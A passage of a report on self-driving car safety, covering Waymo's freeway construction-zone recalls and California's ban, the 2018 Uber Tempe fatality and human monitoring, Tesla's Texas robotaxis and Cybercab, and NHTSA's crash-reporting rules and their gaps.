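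Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and reported it on 12 June. The agency acknowledged the report on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which described the remedy as still under development. The filing gives the number of cars as 3,871, while news reports gave figures between 3,800 and 4,000.

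Waymo installed the new software between 16 and 29 June. The software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave avoiding them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed cars that detected they might be in one. Those cars were also supposed to respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote assistants do more once a car was inside a closure.

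Waymo told NHTSA that its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon" (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)). The cars presumably drove on freeways without public passengers between those dates. Even after public rides resumed, riders had to join a list to get access.

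TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* objected that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways and that Waymo had not been ready to drive on those freeways. This seems right about closures in general, but the arrangement of cones, signs, vehicles and workers differs from site to site and often changes overnight. A company's cars can therefore encounter thousands of closures and still misread another.

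### The fault returns, and California acts

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past a "traffic break" on Highway 280, in which California Highway Patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

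Waymo's next recall filing, as Rivers summarises it, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the same filing on a 6 November update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three cars that entered coned-off lanes did so a few days after that update.

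It is unclear whether these three are a second group or the Burlingame cars under a different date. If the cars of 9 November were the Burlingame ones and the earlier date is correct, the update had not yet been tried when they went wrong. The filing is the better authority on the sequence, since Waymo has the records and no reason to make its own update look worse. On that basis, Waymo had now made three attempts to correct the problem without taking its cars off the freeway for good:

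| Attempt | What Waymo changed | Next known incursions |
|---|---|---|
| After the Phoenix events of April | Better awareness of closures and response to them | Seven cars in the Bay Area on 18 May |
| Recall update, 16 to 29 June | Recognition of construction zones, priorities, speed and remote assistance | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Update of 6 November | Less exposure to closed lanes | Three cars on 9 November |

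The table can't show whether any of the attempts reduced the rate of incursions, because the rate depends on how many closures the cars encountered. Few cars carried the public on freeways in August, and many more probably did by October. The June update may have helped, but the number of freeway trips may have grown faster than the software improved.

The California DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November to bar driverless operation on freeways, and announced the change on 17 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department had reached this view despite Waymo's corrective actions and the restrictions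 already in place.

Waymo replied that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and said the same of all the closed-lane events in its recall. The two freeway recalls list 24 incursions between them. If each had carried a one-in-twenty chance of hitting someone, there would still have been a 29% chance of getting through all 24 without a collision (0.95^24). The clean record therefore can't rule out a risk that would be unacceptable around people working on foot. The real risk may well be much lower, since the cars can usually detect people and brake for them, but the DMV was right not to treat the absence of injuries as proof of safety.

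The order was also much narrower than Cruise's suspension in 2023, because Waymo's cars could still serve city streets. Even so, it came almost six months after the seven Bay Area incursions. At first the department had little reason to intervene, because Waymo had voluntarily taken its cars off the freeway.

Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". This was the second such halt in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The wider halt made sense because closed lanes are no easier to recognise in Arizona than in California.

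KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the issues. This condition leaves unclear what would count as a correction. If updating the software were enough, Waymo could have claimed that it had corrected the school-bus issue on 17 November 2025, when every car had the update. A stricter reading would require evidence that the cars now avoid closed lanes. By the end of November 2026, the question was not yet pressing because Waymo was still working on its remedy.

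### Floodwater and hand signals

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. The first (26E086) concerns the closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. It applies to 4,488 cars with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. The second concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand, and appears to cover the same cars.

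Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the second recall to a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the software presumably treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the officer's instructions. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

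The flooded-road recall came earlier in the year, after an empty Waymo car came to impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). On faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop when it detected water that could be too deep, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Entering the water could then cause "loss of vehicle control", here meaning ordinary skidding or floating. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps on the day of the incident. The recall, filed on 6 May, covers 3,791 cars, by NHTSA's count.

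In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo first tightened its operating limits. This is quicker than repairing the driving software and works even when engineers don't yet know the cause, but it requires knowing in advance where the danger will be. A freeway is easy to mark on a map and a flood warning usually covers a known area, but a school bus can stop on almost any residential street. As Austin's request showed, Waymo could have limited service by time of day to address the school bus problem, but it would have lost morning and afternoon rides.

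Several of these faults resemble the Cruise crash of October 2023, in which the car stopped after running over a pedestrian and then moved off. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then moved off, and one seems to have done the same at a junction when it lost sight of an officer. In each case, the software was better at deciding to stop than at deciding when the reason for stopping had passed. A traffic light turns green when cars may go, but a hidden officer or a person under the car gives no such clear signal.

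### Why a software fix can fail

One possible cause of such failures, which Waymo has documented especially clearly, is that a change in one part of the software can alter behaviour in another. The August 2025 release was meant to improve prediction, but it made an old, unchanged rule about priority vehicles dangerous near school buses. Engineers call this a regression. Testing the new prediction method by itself might not have revealed the problem, because the method could be more accurate on average and still be wrong in the few scenes where the old rule depended on it.

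This explains how the school-bus fault began. It is not known whether another regression caused the incidents after November 2025, but NHTSA's query should establish this. The correction itself changed how the car prioritises driving requirements, and Waymo released it with other changes to behaviour around school buses, so it is harder for outsiders to tell which change helped.

Both faults also involved how the software ranked its priorities. It ranked getting out of the way above waiting for the school bus, and it sometimes ranked avoiding another hazard above staying out of a closed lane. Waymo changed the order in both recalls, but no order is right in every situation. A car that never crosses a line of cones will stay out of work zones, but it will also hit a stopped lorry it could have avoided by swerving into an empty closed lane. So engineers have to make the priority depend on the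 circumstances, and the software must still recognise those circumstances correctly.

Remote staff also gave a wrong answer in Austin on 12 January 2026, but this is the only documented case and can't show how common such errors are. None of the freeway incursions has a known link to an assistant's mistake. In those cases, assistants seem to have been too limited in what they could do, since the June remedy gave them more ability to help a car that had already entered a closed zone.

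The evidence on varied scenes is more indirect. Cars missed ramp signs in Phoenix and drove between cones in the Bay Area, so a fix for the first mistake would not necessarily prevent the second. Waymo has not published enough about the autumn incidents to show whether they involved a new layout or an old one. A repeat would be worse, because it would mean the June software failed at the task it was built for.

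It is fairly safe to infer that Waymo's testing was incomplete. Waymo wrote that it released the school-bus correction "following successful validation", but its cars kept passing buses. Either the tests missed some versions of the original defect or they never covered the other ways a car could end up passing a bus.

Driving on public roads could not have shown in time whether the correction worked. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, when its cars were covering some two million miles a week, or roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Six days passed between the decision to release the correction and the first installations. If the entire fleet had tried out the new software during those six days, it would have driven about 1.7 million miles. Even with the old software, it would have received only one or two citations over that distance, so a clean result would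 have meant very little. Citations understate the number of incidents, so road driving would have been somewhat more informative than this calculation suggests, but Waymo must still have relied heavily on simulation and on replaying recorded encounters. Such tests are good at showing that the car now handles the cases engineers know about.

While the cars stayed on the road, it made sense to update them before the fix was certain to work, since the old software was known to be worse. But it is a mistake to assume that installing an update solves the problem. After an update, a company can count the stopped school buses its cars meet and the times a car sets off too early, and publish both counts. If the updated cars handled 300 buses in a row correctly, their failure rate would probably be below about 1%. A fleet of several thousand cars might meet that many stopped buses quickly during term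 time, and could go on to test for much lower rates.

The same approach would help the DMV decide more reliably when Waymo has corrected its freeway problem. Encounters with closures would be a better measure than miles driven, because most freeway miles contain no closed lanes. The encounters would need to include different layouts, night work and police traffic breaks. The order concerns driverless operation, so Waymo could apparently still collect them with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, who could brake before the car reached the cones.

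## Human monitors and lighter state rules: Uber in Arizona and Tesla in Texas

Waymo could put a safety monitor behind the wheel while testing its cars near closed freeway lanes, but a monitor helps only if they are watching when the software goes wrong. Uber relied on a monitor in Arizona in 2018, and one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Tesla opened its Texas robotaxi service in 2025 with monitors in the cars and began removing them seven months later. Neither state had required the company to show beforehand that its cars were safe.

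### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car traveling at 39 miles an hour hit a 49-year-old woman in Tempe at about 10 p.m. as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 that drove itself along a mapped route, with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

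| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None; the car was doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
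| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The radar detected the woman early enough, when the car was about 350 feet away. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, and it discarded those positions every time it changed the object's classification. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her as a new object each time it reclassified her. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a little history, it assumed she would continue along the lane.

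The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, so the company knew that people crossed this way. Uber was in effect relying on its operators to handle a common hazard that its software could not.

### One second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

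After the pause, the car braked if braking within the software's limit of 0.71 g could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 73 feet from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping from 43 miles an hour takes about 88 feet at 0.71 g, so by Uber's rule the collision was already unavoidable. But police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had acted instantly. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at perhaps half the speed, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

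The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when the British testing centre Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, the Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's braking on, so the conflict could have been fixed earlier.

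### The operator, and who answered for the crash

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

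The board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video. It still caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to suspect that others were too.

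Uber stopped its road tests everywhere on 19 March, the day after the crash. Arizona's governor ordered its testing suspended on 26 March. Uber had already removed the immediate danger by parking its cars, but the order kept it from resuming tests in Arizona. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour.

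Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her conduct was hard to excuse, but she had the least power over the braking rules, the Volvo system and the size of the crew.

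Arizona had asked very little of Uber. A 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct it if necessary. A new order, signed 17 days before the crash, made companies that tested with nobody on board confirm in writing that their cars met certain basic conditions. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it had nothing to submit. The NTSB urged the state to require companies to submit an application that included a plan for managing inattentive operators. It noted in November 2019 that other companies could still test as Uber had.

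### Watching a system that rarely fails

The operator in Tempe broke a clear rule, but lapses of attention are a predictable result of the job. According to the NTSB, research in several fields consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. The experiments it cites include one from 1993 by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, in which volunteers worked on other tasks while an automated system monitored a set of gauges. The volunteers missed many more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well. This gives some support for assigning monitors no other tasks, though a laboratory session is much shorter than a working week.

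An example with invented numbers shows why this undermines the monitor as a safeguard. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the monitor catches 99% of them. The monitor then misses one error every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the software until it makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 miles. At 20 miles an hour, that is 500 hours of driving, or about 14 weeks of shifts, between errors. If the monitor's attention slips and they catch only 90% of errors, they still miss one every 100,000 miles, and the public is no safer than before the software improved.

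Companies can keep monitors more alert. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These measures are sensible, but the camera only checks where operators are looking, and they can look at the road without taking it in.

Whether a monitor can contain a failure also depends on what alerts them to it. In the Cruise crash, a monitor would have felt the impact before the car drove off again. In Tempe, the operator got no signal until a fifth of a second before the impact. The failure there was contained in the sense that it caused only one collision and Uber could ground its fleet overnight, but the operator contributed nothing to this, and her presence had made the design weaker. Uber relied on her to pay attention when it delayed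 the braking and switched off Volvo's system, as did Arizona when it asked for no paperwork.

### Tesla's service in Austin

Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars and a monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Within days, NHTSA was asking about cars that appeared to break traffic laws, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The monitor often watched the road from the front passenger seat, out of reach of the pedals.

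Tesla began running cars without monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of the company. No Texas official had to approve the change, which was gradual. In May, WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reported that the service had fewer than 100 cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that fewer than half were apparently running without a monitor.

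For most of this time, Tesla had NHTSA withhold the entire written narrative in every one of its crash reports as confidential business information, so the public could see that a car had hit something but not how or why. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older reports without the confidentiality claim. Electrek, which had repeatedly criticised the secrecy, found 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a monitor in the car.

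The unredacted crash narratives mostly helped Tesla. In the collection published by EVWire, the average speed was 5.9 miles an hour and there were no major injuries. In one typical case, another driver ran into the back of a Tesla that was waiting to turn left. Tesla could have answered some of its critics months earlier by publishing the narratives. But they also showed that people driving the cars remotely had caused some of the crashes, which outsiders could not have guessed from the redacted versions.

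### Crashes with a remote driver

Tesla's remote staff, unlike Waymo's, can also drive the car themselves. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) describes two low-speed crashes in Austin, each with a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, one of them, in July 2025, happened after the monitor asked remote staff for help. In both crashes, the monitor had a better view than the remote driver and could brake, but did not prevent the collision. One possible reason is that someone who has just handed a problem to a colleague expects the colleague to handle it.

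By autumn the total was five. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, pointed out that every remote takeover in the federal data had ended in a collision. That is nearly meaningless, because the database contains only crashes and would omit any takeover that ended safely. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can work out how risky they are.

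Tesla told lawmakers that it limits remote driving to less than 10 miles an hour and uses it to move badly placed cars without waiting for someone to reach them. That is a reasonable aim, given how long stalled cars blocked San Francisco's streets in December 2025. By Motorhead's reading, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took control in four of the five crashes. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher quoted by WIRED, asked how much of the scene remote drivers can see, how clearly, and with what delay. At 8 miles an hour, a car covers almost 12 feet in one second, so even a short delay matters next to a kerb or a fence.

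Motorhead also found that in two of the five reports Tesla had identified the remote operator only in the narrative, not in the field for the driver. While Tesla withheld the narratives, a reader of either report would have assumed that the software was driving. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 described a person driving remotely at the time of a crash.

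### Is Tesla's record good or bad?

Fortune (2026) counted the first 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own safety reports give an average driver one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash about four times as often, even with human monitors. The comparison is probably unfair to Tesla, because drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, while Tesla had to report even those in which its car was hit while stationary. The mileage was also extrapolated from paid miles, although some of the crashes happened with no passenger on board.

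Motorhead counted 24 crashes without monitors up to September 2026, over nearly two million driverless miles. That is about one every 80,000 miles, which looks slightly better than the earlier rate. This doesn't show that the monitors were useless, because the software changed, the service spread to new cities, and Tesla presumably removed monitors first where the cars drove best. The data also don't include crashes that monitors prevented. Motorhead instead emphasizes the recent rise in driverless crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. It argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, though with so few crashes in a month, some of the rise could be chance.

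The strongest point in Tesla's favour is that most of the crashes were minor. Even the label "hospitalization" can overstate their severity. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September report from Dallas with that label. The car had driven over a pothole at 29 miles an hour, and one rider later alleged having sought medical care. But two or three million miles without a severe injury is too little driving to show that severe injuries will be rare. Uber's test cars had also had mostly minor crashes and incidents before Tempe. The NTSB counted 37 during automated driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

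Critics also object that Tesla relies on cameras without lidar. Lidar works in the dark, so leaving it out removes a useful check. But the Tempe crash is a poor argument for lidar, because Uber's car had lidar, radar and 11 cameras, and its software still misclassified what they detected.

### The Texas permit law

Texas passed Senate Bill 2807, its permit law for commercial driverless vehicles, in 2025. The law took effect that September, but companies did not need an authorisation until 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. By then, Tesla had been carrying passengers for eleven months and removing human monitors for four months. Waymo's cars had also passed Austin's school buses before that date, when the state had no authorisation it could withdraw.

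According to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026), a company must confirm that its vehicles obey traffic law, carry a recording device, use a driving system that complies with federal law and can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails. Much of this was already required. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support* summarises what appears to be the earlier Texas law, which required a recording device, insurance and compliance with traffic rules. The important change is that companies now need an authorisation, which the state can revoke.

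Texas relies on the company's own statements for the rest. *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026), from the Tesla enthusiast site Tesla North, reported that Tesla certified its own software as Level 4, meaning that within its limits the system does all the driving and stops safely without human help. The remote-driving crashes do not disprove this, since a car that stops safely and then waits for a person to move it still qualifies. But California would also have required test mileage and a safety case, and Tesla still has no permission to sell driverless rides there.

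So far the law has been most useful as a source of information. On the day enforcement began, Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported from the state's register that Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas and Waymo had 577. This was the first official count of Tesla's fleet. TxDMV (2026) also opened a process for police and the public to report serious safety concerns. It is unclear whether the department has suspended or restricted any company. The law sets a low threshold for deployment, so its value for safety depends mainly on how readily officials act on those reports.

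### A car without a steering wheel or pedals

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab is a purpose-built robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query, which reviews the evidence behind a manufacturer's claim that a vehicle meets federal standards. Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met all applicable standards. NHTSA will examine how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

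The question matters because many of the standards assume a human driver. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, operates under a federal exemption that requires it to report certain incidents. Tesla presumably avoided such conditions by certifying its car as compliant. The query does not allege a defect, and Tesla may keep running the cars during it.

Federal data listed eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The others involved supervised cars in Austin, Utah, Pennsylvania and Florida. Tesla had fitted the supervised cars with a steering wheel and pedals so that a person could take over. Most of the crashes were at low speed, but one was a 53 mph collision with a passenger car, and injuries were listed as unknown. NHTSA is also considering a petition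 alleging, based on three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026).

In a driverless Cybercab, a passenger who sees a mistake can only ask the car to stop. According to Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the British broadcaster wrote that one he took in Texas ran red lights and then drove past his destination while he was unable to stop it. This is one story from a columnist who writes to entertain, but Tesla could confirm or refute it by releasing the ride's data.

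The missing controls also affect people outside the car. When a Waymo car blocked the way to a burning substation in San Francisco in 2025, firefighters moved it themselves. They would not be able to drive a Cybercab away, so if its software got stuck, the quickest way to clear the road would probably be for one of Tesla's remote drivers to move it.

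## What crash reporting catches and what it misses

The public knows that Tesla's Cybercab had crashed eight times by mid-November 2026 because a federal order, Standing General Order 2021-01, required Tesla to report the crashes to NHTSA. The order applies only when a vehicle hits someone or something, so no such duty applies when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine.

Before NHTSA issued the order in June 2021, it learned of automated-driving crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Federal law lets the agency require anyone to file reports on vehicle safety. The order named 108 companies at first, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 by May 2026. NHTSA issued it to find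 safety defects, and still cites that purpose when it refuses requests to collect more information.

### Who has to report, and about what

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It names the carmakers, suppliers of driving systems and operators of driverless fleets that must report crashes. Private owners and unlisted companies do not have to report. The order also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver keeps watch, but it requires companies to report fewer of those crashes.

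A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without this window, a crash would be missing from the data if the system handed control to a human one second before impact. The rule would have required Uber to report its Tempe crash as an automated-driving crash, even though the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Failed attempts to switch the system on during the window also count. The rule may not cover some crashes involving remote driving. If a remote driver had been steering for a full minute before a crash, the automated system was arguably not engaged, although Tesla did report its five crashes with remote drivers.

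A "crash" is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If it brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the company must treat the robotaxi as involved once someone alleges that its braking contributed. But because the definition requires an impact, a literal reading excludes cases where a passenger is hurt when the robotaxi brakes hard and stops short of an obstacle.

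The deadline runs from when a company has "notice", which means information from any source and in any form. A signal from the car, a news story, a customer's complaint and a lawsuit all count, even if unverified. First reports can therefore be wrong or incomplete, but a company can't delay reporting until it finishes its own investigation. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

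### Five days, a month or never

A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which:

- someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- an airbag inflates; or
- a vehicle needs towing (for automated driving systems only, not Level 2).

These conditions apply to every person and vehicle in the crash, not just the robotaxi and its passengers. If a driver rear-ends a robotaxi and only the driver's car needs towing, the five-day deadline still applies.

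A company must report a less serious crash involving an automated driving system by the fifteenth of the following month if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. If there was some property damage, but less than that, it must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or an object. For example, the company must include a crash in its monthly report if a robotaxi scrapes a gate and does $200 of damage. If another driver bumps a robotaxi at a red light and does $600 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it unless one of the five-day conditions applies.

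This rule mostly excludes crashes in which the robotaxi did nothing wrong. It also excludes some in which the robotaxi stopped abruptly for a shadow and the driver behind tapped its bumper. Fifty of those in a month would be a good early sign of a fault in detecting obstacles, but the company would not have to report any of them. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published that May, NHTSA concedes that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. It answers that severe cases remain reportable and that it has learned from thousands of reports that those on minor crashes are seldom useful. That is probably true of individual minor crashes, but they are the most frequent kind, so a pattern would show up in them first.

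### From one day to five

The first amendment, in August 2021, only moved the reports to a web portal. The second, which took effect in May 2023, gave companies five days to report crashes that involved only a tow-away or an airbag deployment (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) still required a report within one day and an update on the tenth day if a crash involved a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user.

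The new administration kept the order but loosened it, despite speculation early in 2025 about a repeal. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares the two versions. The one-day reporting deadline became five days. Instead of filing a fixed ten-day update, companies now update a report only when they learn something materially new about certain items, including the narrative. They no longer have to file when they have nothing to report or when another company has already reported the same crash. The $1,000 rule is also new, since the previous version covered every crash with an automated driving system engaged, whatever the cost of the damage.

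Sidley's comparison omits one definition that has become narrower. In 2023 a crash "involved" a vulnerable road user if the person was injured in any way or had allegedly influenced how any of the vehicles drove. Now it does so only if a vehicle hits the person. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a robotaxi, the robotaxi brakes, and a van hits it from behind. In 2023 the company had to report that crash within one day. Now the requirement depends on how much the van damaged the robotaxi and on the other ordinary conditions, and the company may not have to report the crash at all.

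The extra four days matter less than they might seem to, because a serious crash usually reaches the news within hours and NHTSA can't order a fleet off the road overnight anyway. Still, a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's was in late 2025, would cover more than a million miles in that time with the same software. Losing the ten-day update may be worse than the delay, because the update made someone at the company look at the crash again, although at Cruise it produced only a second incomplete report.

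Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that NHTSA had stopped requiring some reports and done little about companies that underreport. The remaining reports are still useful. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

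### Five events, one report

The order's limits are easiest to see by applying it to the kinds of failure that have caused the most trouble since 2022.

| Event | Federal crash report | How such events came to light |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits and injures a pedestrian | Within five days | Company reports, police, witnesses |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | None | School-bus cameras, a television station, police citations |
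| A robotaxi drives into a closed freeway lane | None | Police, riders' videos, later Waymo's recall filings |
| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance | None | Fire-department and dispatch logs |
| A power cut leaves a fleet standing at junctions | None | Residents' videos, city records, figures a state judge requested |

Small changes in the facts can have odd effects on whether a crash or near miss must be reported. If the car in the closed lane flattens a traffic cone, the company must report it, whatever the cone cost, because the crash damaged property and involved no other vehicle. No report is due if the car passes a foot away from a road worker at 50 miles an hour, or if the patient in the delayed ambulance dies, because no vehicle hit anything. If a driver runs into a robotaxi stalled at a dark junction, the company must report the crash only if the damage exceeds $1,000 or one of the five-day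 conditions applies.

NHTSA can learn of the other four events without a crash report. It opened its school-bus inquiry after a television station aired the Atlanta video. Companies must also report a safety defect whether or not it has caused a crash, which is why Waymo's filings describe the school-bus and freeway incidents in such detail. But that duty begins only once the company decides that a defect exists. In the school-bus case, Waymo made that decision ten weeks after the first event it knew of. If one of its cars had hit a child, NHTSA would have received a report within five days.

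Informal sources also capture some failures better than others. A school bus can carry a camera and has a driver with good reason to complain, but the road crew may be the only witnesses to a failure in a closed freeway lane at three in the morning. Failures in front of cameras are therefore likely to look more common, relative to others, than they are.

### Why NHTSA declined to collect near misses

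NHTSA published its notice because it needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information from companies. The last approval, from March 2023, was for three years. NHTSA had asked for comments in March 2026 and received 14, four of them from one person. Most supported renewal. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, called the order "the primary structured mechanism" through which NHTSA receives timely incident data. Most commenters also wanted changes, but NHTSA left the order as it was.

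NHTSA replied that reporting near misses, where there is no impact, "would increase the reporting burden", and that adding new kinds of report would undo its work of concentrating on those that had most informed its investigations. The present burden is light by its own estimates, at 19,208 hours a year across 110 companies, or about 175 hours each. But NHTSA also allows two hours of engineers', managers' and lawyers' time for each crash report. At that rate, reporting 10,000 near misses would take 20,000 hours, more than companies now spend on all their reports. This is a good objection to requiring a written report for every near miss, but a weak one to requiring monthly counts that software could compile from the cars' logs.

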